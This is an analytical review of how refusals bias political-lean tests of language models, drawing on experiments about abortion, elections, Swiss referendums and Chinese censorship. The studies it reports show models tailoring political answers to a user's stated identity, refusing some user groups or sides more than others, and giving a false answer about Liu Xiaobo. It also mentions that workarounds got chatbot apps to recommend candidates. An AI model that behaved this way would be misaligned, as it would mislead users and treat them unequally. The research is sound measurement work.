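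Partial refusals have a similar effect if the tester pools all the answers. If the second model answered the abortion pair in 20 of 100 runs and the other two pairs every time, it would have 18 + 50 + 50 progressive answers out of 220, or 54%. Calculating a lean for each pair and averaging the three would bring the figure back to 63%, though the abortion lean would rest on only 20 answers. Averaging can't restore the figure if the model never answers one of the pairs.

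Midpoint coding doesn't fix the problem either. It would give the model that refused on abortion a score of 50% on that topic and an average of 50%, the same as before. A tester can instead limit the comparison to pairs that both models answered, which correctly shows them as equal. But with 20 models, the pairs that all of them answered may be few and bland. *Poli-Bias* warns that the version of its bias score that excludes refusals and rejected premises uses a different set of replies for each model, so it can compare a model with itself but not with the others.

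### Refusal as an outcome of its own

A tester can report refusals separately instead of scoring them on the political scale. Model X then has an answer rate of 10% and a lean of 80% (49% to 94%), and Y has an answer rate of 100% and a lean of 60%. Kashif and colleagues recommend this, with the refusal rate broken down by the groups that the test compares. Separate reporting requires no guess about missing answers, but it gives no single ranking, and readers may treat a high refusal rate as proof of fairness. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, how often models chose the neutral option was almost unrelated to how biased their other answers were.

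Timoneda built an experiment around this approach, with 7,500 conversations across six models. He registered the plan before collecting the data. Each conversation began with seven scripted messages in which a user revealed a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion there were five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, plus a condition in which the user revealed nothing. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each combination of model, topic and identity had 50 conversations, and the models ran at their default settings.

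Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also served as judges. They first labelled each answer as a refusal or a position, using the ownership rule, and then scored the positions from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed on the label for 93.9% of the answers, and Timoneda excluded the answers they disagreed on. The main results held with either judge alone.

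The comparison with human judgement is weaker. Timoneda had hand-scored 700 answers from an earlier pilot, and the judges excluded 555 of them as refusals or disputed cases. Timoneda had scored 347 of these as a neutral 5 and the other 208 as a 6 or 7, so the judges found no view in some replies that Timoneda had read as leaning slightly towards legal abortion. The reported correlation of 0.74 between the judges' scores and Timoneda's uses only the remaining 145 answers, all from one system that never argued for restricting abortion.

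GPT-5.5 refused to answer 7% of the time on abortion, while the other five models refused between 76% and 100% of the time. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, four of those five refused to answer the first question every time, and Grok 4.3 refused 98% of the time. An ordinary test without user identities would have found a usable lean for hardly any model except GPT-5.5.

Timoneda measured how far the models moved towards the user by numbering the identities from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal) and fitting a line to the scores. A slope of 1 means that the answer rises by one point with each step towards the liberal end. The last column gives the difference between the answers to the two extreme identities, estimated with a method that accounts for refusals.

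| Model | Refused | Slope, answers only | Slope, refusals scored 5 | Worst-case bounds on the slope | Lee bounds on the gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 | 7.8 to 8.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 | 3.3 to 4.6 |
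| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 | −0.4 to 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none | none | −3.00 to 3.00 | none |

Scoring refusals as 5 makes DeepSeek appear to adjust its answers to the user about half as much as GPT does. When refusals are excluded, its adjustment is about twice as large, with average scores ranging from 0.1 for strongly conservative users to 8.2 for those at the liberal end.

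Midpoint coding can exaggerate a difference as well as flatten it. On climate change, where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, Gemma's answers were close to 10 for nearly everyone, but it refused climate sceptics about half the time. Scoring those refusals at 5 raised its slope from 0.20 to 0.69, making a difference in refusal rates look like a difference in the answers.

On abortion, Claude refused to answer most users 97% of the time but answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time. Those users received 48 of the 65 answers in which it took a position, so its average position mostly reflects what it told them. This is the mix effect again, but it comes from differences between users instead of questions.

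### Different behaviour with the same average

Timoneda argues against using a single average because it can't distinguish quite different kinds of behaviour. Under midpoint coding, a model scores 5 if it refuses every abortion question, if it gives everyone the same balanced compromise, or if it tells liberals that abortion should be legal and conservatives that it should be banned. Only the model that gives everyone the compromise takes the position that a score of 5 represents.

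Two versions of Grok come close to this in practice. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Yet when Grok 3 did answer, it gave strongly liberal users an average of 9.2 and moderately conservative users 1.9. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7. (Timoneda collected the Grok 3 conversations before registering the study and used one judge for this comparison.)

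A model may also show a lean before it refuses. In an exploratory analysis, the judges scored the replies to the user's opening statements about abortion. Gemma's replies to the third statement from strongly liberal users averaged 7.0, although it later refused every direct question. DeepSeek's replies to the last statement averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

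The models' answers on other topics make it unlikely that they refused because they were unable to take sides. All six moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six condemned Nazism, even to users who had expressed sympathy for it, and on climate change only Grok gave sceptics markedly weaker answers. The Nazism result needed a correction because the judges saw each answer without the question. When a model answered only "Yes" to whether Nazism was evil, one judge often gave 5 and the other 0.

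### Which results survive the missing answers

The worst-case bounds in the table come from replacing every refused abortion answer with whichever end of the scale flattens the slope most, and then with whichever end steepens it most. Gemma gave no answers at all, so its steepest possible pattern is 10 for both liberal identities and 0 for both conservative ones, a slope of 3. Only GPT's bounds stay above zero. On Catalan independence, the other contested topic, GPT's slope ranged from 1.15 to 1.17 and DeepSeek's from 0.69 to 2.44, so both stayed above zero. DeepSeek had refused only 35% of the time on that topic.

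A model that refuses three-quarters of the time could not pass this check, however strongly its answers followed the user. Timoneda therefore added a narrower check that was not in the registered plan. It is based on *Lee bounds*, a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009, which assumes that switching the user from one identity to the other can add answers but never remove any.

DeepSeek answered about 26% of the abortion questions from strongly liberal users and 16% of those from strongly conservative ones. If the assumption holds, any conversation that got an answer with the conservative user would also have got one with the liberal user. So of every 26 answers to liberal users, about 16 would also have been given to conservative users, and about 10 would not. We don't know which 10, but removing the 10 highest scores gives the lowest possible average for the other 16, and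 removing the 10 lowest gives the highest. Subtracting the conservative average from each gives a gap between 7.8 and 8.4 points on the 0–10 scale.

By this standard, the abortion results hold for GPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, though only barely for Mistral, whose 95% confidence interval starts at 0.02. The Catalan independence results hold for GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral. Claude's result on abortion and Grok's on Catalan independence do not hold. In both cases, the model answered one extreme far more often than the other, so the method has to discard about 90% of the group answered more often. Only the difference in response rates between the two extremes remains firm in these cases.

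The assumption is harder to justify for models than for people. All 50 conversations with a given identity use the same scripted messages, and whether a model answers depends partly on random sampling, so a conversation that would get an answer under either identity is rather hypothetical. The refusal rates are consistent with the assumption but can't confirm it, because changing the identity could add answers in some conversations and remove a smaller number in others.

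### Estimating willingness and lean separately

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In 2025, researchers adapted it to the political bias of language models in two stages, the first for whether a model answers and the second for which side it takes. A simple version for statement pairs would be:

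chance of an answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w − s)))

chance of picking a, given an answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − c)))

Here w is the model's willingness to answer and s is the pair's sensitivity. In the second line, θ is the model's lean, c is the lean at which a model would be evenly split on that pair, and k is how sharply the pair separates models with different leans. A model with a willingness of 1 would answer a pair with a sensitivity of 0 in 73% of runs and a pair with a sensitivity of 3 in 12%.

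This handles the mix effect better than averaging does. If nearly every model that answers the abortion pair picks the progressive statement, the method estimates that tendency from their answers and doesn't rate a model as more conservative merely for skipping the pair. In the earlier example, the two models with identical leans would get similar estimates of θ, based on the pairs they both answered.

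This method makes assumptions that the other conventions don't need. The second stage infers a model's lean on the questions it refused from its lean on the ones it answered, which fails if the model refuses precisely where its lean is strongest or different. It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's lean across all the pairs, although a model may be progressive on welfare and conservative on crime. And the method needs many models and many pairs to estimate so many quantities, so it would be poorly suited to a test like Anomify's, which has three pairs per dimension.

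## Which questions and which sides do models refuse?

Refusals have little effect on a model's measured lean if they are unrelated to the side the model would have taken. For example, if a model would pick the progressive statement on 60 of 100 pairs and the conservative one on the rest, but refuses 40 pairs regardless of side, it would still pick the progressive statement on about 60% of the pairs it answers.

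| Pairs it refuses | Answers left | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of the 60 progressive, 16 of the 40 conservative | 36 progressive, 24 conservative | 60% progressive |
| 10 of the 60 progressive, 30 of the 40 conservative | 50 progressive, 10 conservative | 83% progressive |

In the first row, the tester only loses some precision. In the second, the measured lean is wrong by 23 points, and the answer rate doesn't reveal the error because it is 60% in both rows. More runs wouldn't correct it, since the same pairs would be missing again.

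Testers rarely know what the refused answers would have been. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, studied a case outside politics where the correct answers were known. They had models guess the race of voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records each person's self-reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. A conventional tool called pyethnicity labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time overall, but it was right 90.0% of the time on the voters Haiku labelled. Haiku's apparent advantage came from mostly skipping the names that were hard to classify.

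The missing labels also distorted the age comparison between White and Black voters. Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than those in the full sample. The true age gap between White and Black voters in the sample was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Wrong labels caused some of that error, so filling in the missing labels with another tool removed only part of it.

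### Arguments for and against

In a political test, the tester can at least check whether models refuse the two sides of an issue equally often. Amayuelas and colleagues did this with 11 models, which they asked to write passages for and against 14 topics. Refusals were rare, at 790 out of 73,914 passages, and three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen-Plus) produced 84% of them. But the models refused to argue against a topic 554 times and for it 194 times, a ratio of 2.86.

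The imbalance remains without the three models that refused often. The other eight together declined 101 requests to argue against and 19 to argue for, more than five times as many. Individual models varied a lot. GPT-5.4 mini declined about 11% of the requests to argue against and 5% of those to argue for, while Kimi K2 declined 33 of 2,240 requests to argue against and 1 of 2,240 to argue for.

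This doesn't mean that the models refuse right-wing positions in particular, because "against" covered positions from both sides. It meant opposing migration flows, gender policies or environmental policies, which are mostly right-wing positions, but also opposing national identity or defence operations, which are more often left-wing ones. Almost everyone supports some of the other things the models were asked to oppose. One template produces a request for an editorial "against gender equality policies", and another could produce a request for a report "against democracy". A model may decline these because they sound hostile, regardless of which party they favour. The counts for each model don't show which topics caused the difference.

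The models also treated the two sides unequally when they didn't refuse. They hedged more when arguing against something than when arguing for it, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. A judge model compared the help given to the two sides and found that even the four models that almost never refused gave less equal help on gender, immigration and climate change than on other topics.

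### Topics and users

Models can also refuse the same question more often for some users than for others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed a short description of an invented user before each survey question, with 2,700 profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Most of their open-weight models refused less than 1% of the time. Three of the models that refused more often did so unevenly on the first attempt:

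| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user | Most-refused topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% | Gaza (59%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% | Abortion (23%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% | Abortion (72%) |

All three models refused conservative profiles more often than liberal ones, and both Llama models did so on every topic. Llama 3.1 refused neutral users at almost the same rate as conservatives and answered liberals more often. Claude Haiku refused neutral users least, so naming either ideology made a refusal more likely. The direction can also differ between models from the same company. In Timoneda's abortion experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users more often than any other group.

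Refusal rates didn't always differ most by the user's ideology. Llama 3.1 refused users described as Indigenous 43% of the time and every other racial group between 25% and 31% of the time. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku refused users described as White most often.

The choice of topics affects any comparison between companies. Claude Haiku refused 72% of the abortion questions but only 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine, while Llama 3.1 refused questions about Gaza most often. Abortion was also the most-refused topic for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (30%) and GPT-6 Luna (17%). In a test with both abortion and Gaza pairs, Claude's missing answers would therefore be mostly about abortion, while Llama would be missing many answers about Gaza. Refusals also depend on how a question is presented. In Barmettler's Swiss study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German referendum questions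 in a brief format but 13% with full context.

Uneven refusals don't always change the result much. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to liberal users differed from its answers to conservative ones, on a five-point scale. When they recalculated the difference using only the combinations of question and profile that the model had answered for both ideologies, it fell from 0.61 to 0.58 for Claude Haiku and from 1.12 to 1.08 for Llama 4 Scout.

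This check can't include questions where the model refused one or both sides. Claude Haiku's worst-case bounds run from −0.05 to 1.15, so the missing answers could have cancelled the difference. But when the researchers reran the refused prompts, the recovered answers alone showed a difference of 0.47. This suggests that the refused questions follow the same pattern as the others, perhaps more weakly.

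Even after reruns, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 47% of the prompts with conservative profiles and 37% of those with liberal ones, usually because it wrote an overview of the issue without stating a rating. Its explicit refusals on the first attempt had differed little between groups, so counting only those would have missed most of the problem. Matching lowered its difference from 1.06 to 0.90, and the researchers left the model out of this part of the study.

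### Countries and languages

The largest differences in refusal rates come from questions about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 such questions, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government had censored elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

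Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question made much less difference than the country where a company had built the model. This is evidence against the explanation that Chinese training text contains little about censored events, since language should then matter a great deal. The gap between countries was also much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. This is evidence against weaker technology as the explanation, since it should cause trouble on all kinds of questions.

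Pan and Xu think the most likely cause is regulation. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit, among other things, content that harms the nation's image. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before then. Pan and Xu note that their study is observational and doesn't prove the cause, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

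A count of refusals also misses false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. A script that sorts replies into answers and refusals would count this reply as an answer.

*Poli-Bias* looks for uneven refusals inside a single pair of requests. Each pair describes the same invented act of war twice, with the countries swapped. In one example, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the other version Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russian civilians. The model then has to classify the act in law, rate its severity or defend one of the countries. Two of the seven models had almost the same overall refusal rate for countries in conflict or political tension, but they refused in different ways:

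| Model | Replies that refuse fully | Pairs with both versions refused | Pairs with only one refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 18.0% |

(The third column is calculated from the other two.) GPT-OSS usually refused both versions or neither, while Qwen often helped with one and refused the other. In 22.3% of pairs, Qwen rejected the premise of only one version, for example by objecting that the events never happened. Some of these pairs were also ones where it refused only one version.

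These differences count toward the study's bias score, which runs from 0 to 15. Qwen's score was 4.96 with all pairs and 3.56 without the pairs that contained a refusal. GPT-OSS had the lowest score of the seven models, 2.87, partly because refusing for both countries counts as equal treatment, even though the user gets no help with either.

The one-sided refusals don't show that Qwen consistently protects one country, since it could refuse to discuss Russia as the attacker in one scenario and Ukraine in the next. They may also overstate the difference between versions, because nearly all the replies came from runs at temperature 0, which can turn a slightly higher chance of refusing one version into a refusal every time.

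### Why scoring one reply at a time misses the difference

*Poli-Bias* can detect a one-sided refusal because its judge evaluates both replies together. Many tests of bias score each reply separately, often after discarding the refusals. Kashif and colleagues tested how that procedure handles a difference in refusal rates.

They used two sets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one set, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person or working with them. In the other, they asked what should be done in areas such as housing assistance. Three small models together gave 360 replies to each set, or 720 in all. All 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model that also refused often in the study of user profiles.

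| Prompt set | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about a situation | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| What should be done | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

The researchers then scored the answers alone with seven instruments, and scored them again with the refusals put back. Two instruments were word lists, one was a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments, and four were language models acting as judges. The last column below gives the ratio of bias measured towards North Koreans to bias measured towards Americans in the first set, so 1 means no difference.

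| Instrument | Refusals flagged as biased (first set, second set) | Ratio for answers only → with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2%, 3% | 2.16 → 1.95 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 100%, 100% | 0.79 → 1.18 |
| toxic-bert (classifier) | 0%, 0% | none |
| Gemma 3, 4.3B (judge) | 86%, 69% | about 1 → about 1 |
| Gemma 3, 1B (judge) | 98%, 99% | about 1 → about 1 |
| Llama 3.1 (judge) | 14%, 9% | 2.38 → 2.03 |
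| Mistral (judge) | 2%, 0% | 4.96 → 3.78 |

HurtLex seems to have detected the difference, but only by accident, because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list of hurtful words. Without that entry, the ratio with refusals included was 0.77. The two Gemma judges flagged nearly everything, so their high figures for refusals mean little. The Llama and Mistral judges distinguished between replies and rated most refusals as unbiased, so including refusals lowered their ratios, as it did with Bias-Lexicon.

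The arithmetic shows why. If a model refuses a share q of the prompts about a group, the group's average score is:

average score = q × (score of a refusal) + (1 − q) × (average score of the answers)

Suppose the answers about both groups have an average bias score of 0.5 and a polite refusal scores 0. Llama's refusal rates in the first set were 72% for North Koreans and 33% for Americans, so the averages would be 0.14 and 0.33, and the group with more refusals would appear to face less bias. If a refusal scored 1 instead, the average for North Koreans would be higher than the average for Americans, but a reader could not tell whether the model had refused more often or written worse answers.

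A better judge wouldn't solve this, because "I can't assist with that request" reads the same whoever the prompt is about and doesn't show how often the other group receives it. The Llama judge did flag 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of them its explanation described the refusal itself as unequal service. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans, because it was given only one reply at a time. Combining several instruments that score single replies doesn't help either. The difference appears only when the two sets of replies are compared, and two counts (43 of 60 and 20 of 60) are enough to show it.

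A script that counts the answer letters in a paired political test also misses differences in refusal rates, because a refusal adds nothing to either side's count. If a model refused conservative users twice as often as liberal ones but split its remaining answers evenly for both, its measured lean would be 50% for each group.

Kashif and colleagues present their result as proof that such a gap can exist and don't estimate how common it is. All the refusals came from one model, the three models had between 4 and 8 billion weights, and the researchers designed the prompts to provoke bias. They tested nationality and mental health, not political ideology. The argument about scoring doesn't depend on these details, but the study doesn't show that the ratios of 2.15 and 1.76 hold for large commercial models or political questions.

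### When a refusal has a reason

Developers can argue that many refusals are justified. A company may decide that its model should not take sides on abortion, or a law may forbid certain answers. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may have refused prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) attributes refusals on politically sensitive prompts to both technical and normative choices.

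*Poli-Bias* offers evidence that models may treat paired scenarios unevenly because only one version fits how the two countries actually relate, and the models correct only the implausible one. When the researchers told the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's bias score fell by about 1.1 points. When they moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year covered by the models' training data, the share of pairs in which Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of only one version rose from 22.3% to 27.8%. Some of the uneven treatment is therefore probably factual correction, but a user who asks about the less believable version still gets a different analysis.

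Refusals limit the measurement even when there is a good reason for them. If a law prevents a model from answering half the questions, its measured lean describes only the other half. The reason does affect the conclusion about the model, because different reasons predict different patterns of refusal. A rule against taking sides on abortion should produce similar refusal rates for liberal and conservative users, so Claude Haiku's rates of 25.5% and 16.2% across all topics need some further explanation. A legal ban should increase refusals on the banned subjects but not on harmless ones, which is roughly what Pan and Xu found.

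Equal refusal rates are also the right standard only when the two requests deserve equal treatment. Most people would expect equal treatment for two mainstream positions on taxes, but many would accept a model that writes a report in favour of democracy and refuses to write one against it. Testers have to decide which pairs deserve equal treatment, and their decision is more credible if they make it before anyone counts the refusals.

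## Does a forced choice predict what a model says in ordinary use?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what a new tariff will do to prices, or for help with a letter to a newspaper, than to ask it to reply "a" or "b" about abortion. A forced choice can predict the model's answers to such requests only if the model favors the same side when it isn't told to choose.

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues doubted that a forced choice predicts ordinary use, and argued that a side a model takes only when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. They read 100 of the invalid answers that their ten models gave to the Political Compass Test when not instructed to pick an option. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were plain refusals.

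They then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write about the same 62 propositions, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. The multiple-choice and free-text prompts each had ten wordings. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions in most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them in most free-text wordings. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

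About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved the models to the right, and most changes on social ones moved them in the libertarian direction. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may just have agreed more readily when they chose from a list. The test designers' wording of each proposition determines whether agreeing with it looks left-wing or right-wing. The effect may be smaller with statement pairs, because the model doesn't have to agree or disagree with a single proposition. Both models are also very old.

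Röttger and colleagues concluded from this that models should be tested in the kind of use that worries the tester, and that each claim should be limited to the setting of the test. This advice has held up better than the percentages they reported. In 2026, several groups ran tests that allow settings to be compared.

### The model and the app

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran a forced-choice test on October 21, 13 days before the US midterm elections. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races, submitting each question three times through the companies' APIs with web search left on. The prompt named the race but no candidates, and continued: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by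 Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

Both percentages leave out refusals, which were common. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts from Convovo's public data:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,437 | 1,437 |
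| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Lean | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |
| Worst-case bounds on the lean | 76% to 98% | 67% to 94% |

(The bounds are calculated from the counts, excluding the few answers that named other candidates.) Even if every refusal had gone to the party each model chose less often, GPT would still have favoured Democrats and Grok Republicans, so the refusals can't explain the contrast. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents a share of answers, which leaves out refusals, as a share of races. Grok named a Republican in 66% of all its runs.

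GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not just picking the likely winner.

OpenAI objected that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation and that a test of the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo's own results support the second point. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused when the researchers asked them the same question they had put to the API, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

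The API result is still relevant. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from both apps, and these recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. The apps therefore seem to block a choice that the models would otherwise make. Other companies also build products on the same APIs, with their own instructions, and OpenAI's reply about ChatGPT doesn't cover those products.

Web search is also part of the product, and it seems to have greatly affected Grok's answers. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 races with search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races, picked a Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. In a fuller run of all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

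Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and which sources it finds. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the social network X in 41%, whereas GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for Grok is weaker than it looks. In the rerun of 30 races without search, Grok gave only three answers, too few to establish a lean. The new prompt also supplied names and parties, so removing search was not the only change. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers had not written and could not read.

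For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested the ChatGPT app in the accounts of existing users. A browser extension installed by 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races sent political questions through their accounts between October 31 and November 3. In the voting-advice questions, the user named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for in the state's Senate race. Two judge models found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers.

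In Convovo's test, GPT named a candidate in 78% of runs, far more often than ChatGPT did in the Princeton audit. The tests differed in wording as well as product, since only Convovo told the model not to hedge. Convovo's check of the apps suggests that the product alone accounts for much of the gap, because ChatGPT refused there despite the same instruction.

### Choosing a side and writing a text

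An answer can favour one side without recommending anyone. To look for this, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's election in September. Most of the proposals came from three voting aids. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media caption, selected from a collection based on real user requests. They wrote each combination as a neutral prompt, a prompt that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. They submitted each of the resulting 24,717 prompts once to each model at temperature 0, for a total of 148,302 submissions.

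A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into five classes from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals as a sixth. Refusals made up 0.9% of texts overall, and DeepSeek had the highest rate, at 2.9%. The team has not yet finished checking the judge's classifications against those of human readers.

In the neutral version, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true of Grok on only nine, and on 50 proposals at least half of Grok's texts argued exclusively in favour. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, which reflects the prompts more than the models' politics. In the paper's English example, the "neutral" request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favours one side.

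The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. They scored each text from −2 (only con) to +2 (only pro), averaged the scores for each proposal, and measured the distance to each party's position on the same scale. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52, but no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons.

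Another reason for caution is that GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats could come from the scoring scale rather than from shared views. A party could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal, but never 0, which is the score for a balanced text. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be 2 points from a party with a firm view and 1 point from a party with a mild one. Its closest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whatever those answers were. GPT's texts come close to this case.

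Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the press release about the study, presents Grok as the exception. On the party distances, Grok is in the middle as well, almost exactly as far from the Social Democrats as from the centre-right Moderates. It stands out on particular issues:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
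|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |

Grok generally wrote more one-sided texts in favour of proposals, which could explain some of its high scores. This tendency can't explain its result on a third legal gender, where 37 of its 77 replies argued against the proposal and 12 argued for it, while the other models leaned in favour on average.

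One GPT model almost always picked Democrats when forced to name a candidate, but another wrote balanced text on most Swedish proposals. Some of that difference may come from the country rather than the task. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with the same kind of writing tasks found that all its models leaned towards the Democrats on American issues.

The side the user asked for affected the texts far more than any default did. Between 97% and 99% of each model's texts argued against a proposal when the prompt described it as a bad idea, and between 83% and 93% argued for it when the prompt described it as a good idea. Someone who asks for a speech for one side will usually get it, and the model's forced choice is then almost useless for predicting the text.

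### Two forced choices that disagree

A forced choice may not even predict another forced choice. Barmettler gave models the questions from the Swiss voting aid Smartvote and then asked them to vote in real Swiss referendums, both at temperature 0. On Smartvote, he compared 66 models with 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. The models came from 27 families and five countries, but all fell in one narrow region to the left of the average member. Neither country of origin nor open weights made a detectable difference.

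The referendum test used 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave each model the summary from the government's official booklet and compared its yes or no answers with the parties' voting recommendations. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave enough answers for both comparisons.

For each model, he calculated the rank correlation between a party's left-right position and the model's agreement with it. A negative value means that agreement is lower for parties further to the right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. On Smartvote, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats slightly more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points, and five of the eight agreed with it more than with any other party.

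All eight correlations moved in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight models in this test). Barmettler found no sign that a model's position on Smartvote predicts its direction on the referendums. The correlation between the two was −0.25, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to +0.6, so eight models are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

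He suggests that models may agree with progressive principles but reject concrete bills that come with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more bills will agree with them less, even if it favors neither left nor right. Grok and Mistral did reject most bills, voting yes in 3 and 8 of the 48 referendums respectively. Grok rejected 91% of the bills where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general tendency to reject change doesn't explain their results.

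Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote in 97.9% of the Swiss referendums, and news about most of them was probably in its training data. Barmettler found no significant drop for referendums held after a model's release, though he had few of these, only eight each for Llama and Cohere's Command A. He argues that memorization can't explain the shift between parties. But it could contribute if the centrist parties were usually on the winning side, because repeating the results would then make a model agree with them most often.

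Temperature 0 turns even a slight preference into a fixed vote, so a small change in probability between the two formats could reverse many votes. Smartvote also offered four answers, while the referendums offered two. Barmettler shows that this difference in scale can't reverse the direction of the pattern by itself, but he can't fully separate the effect of scale from a real change in behaviour.

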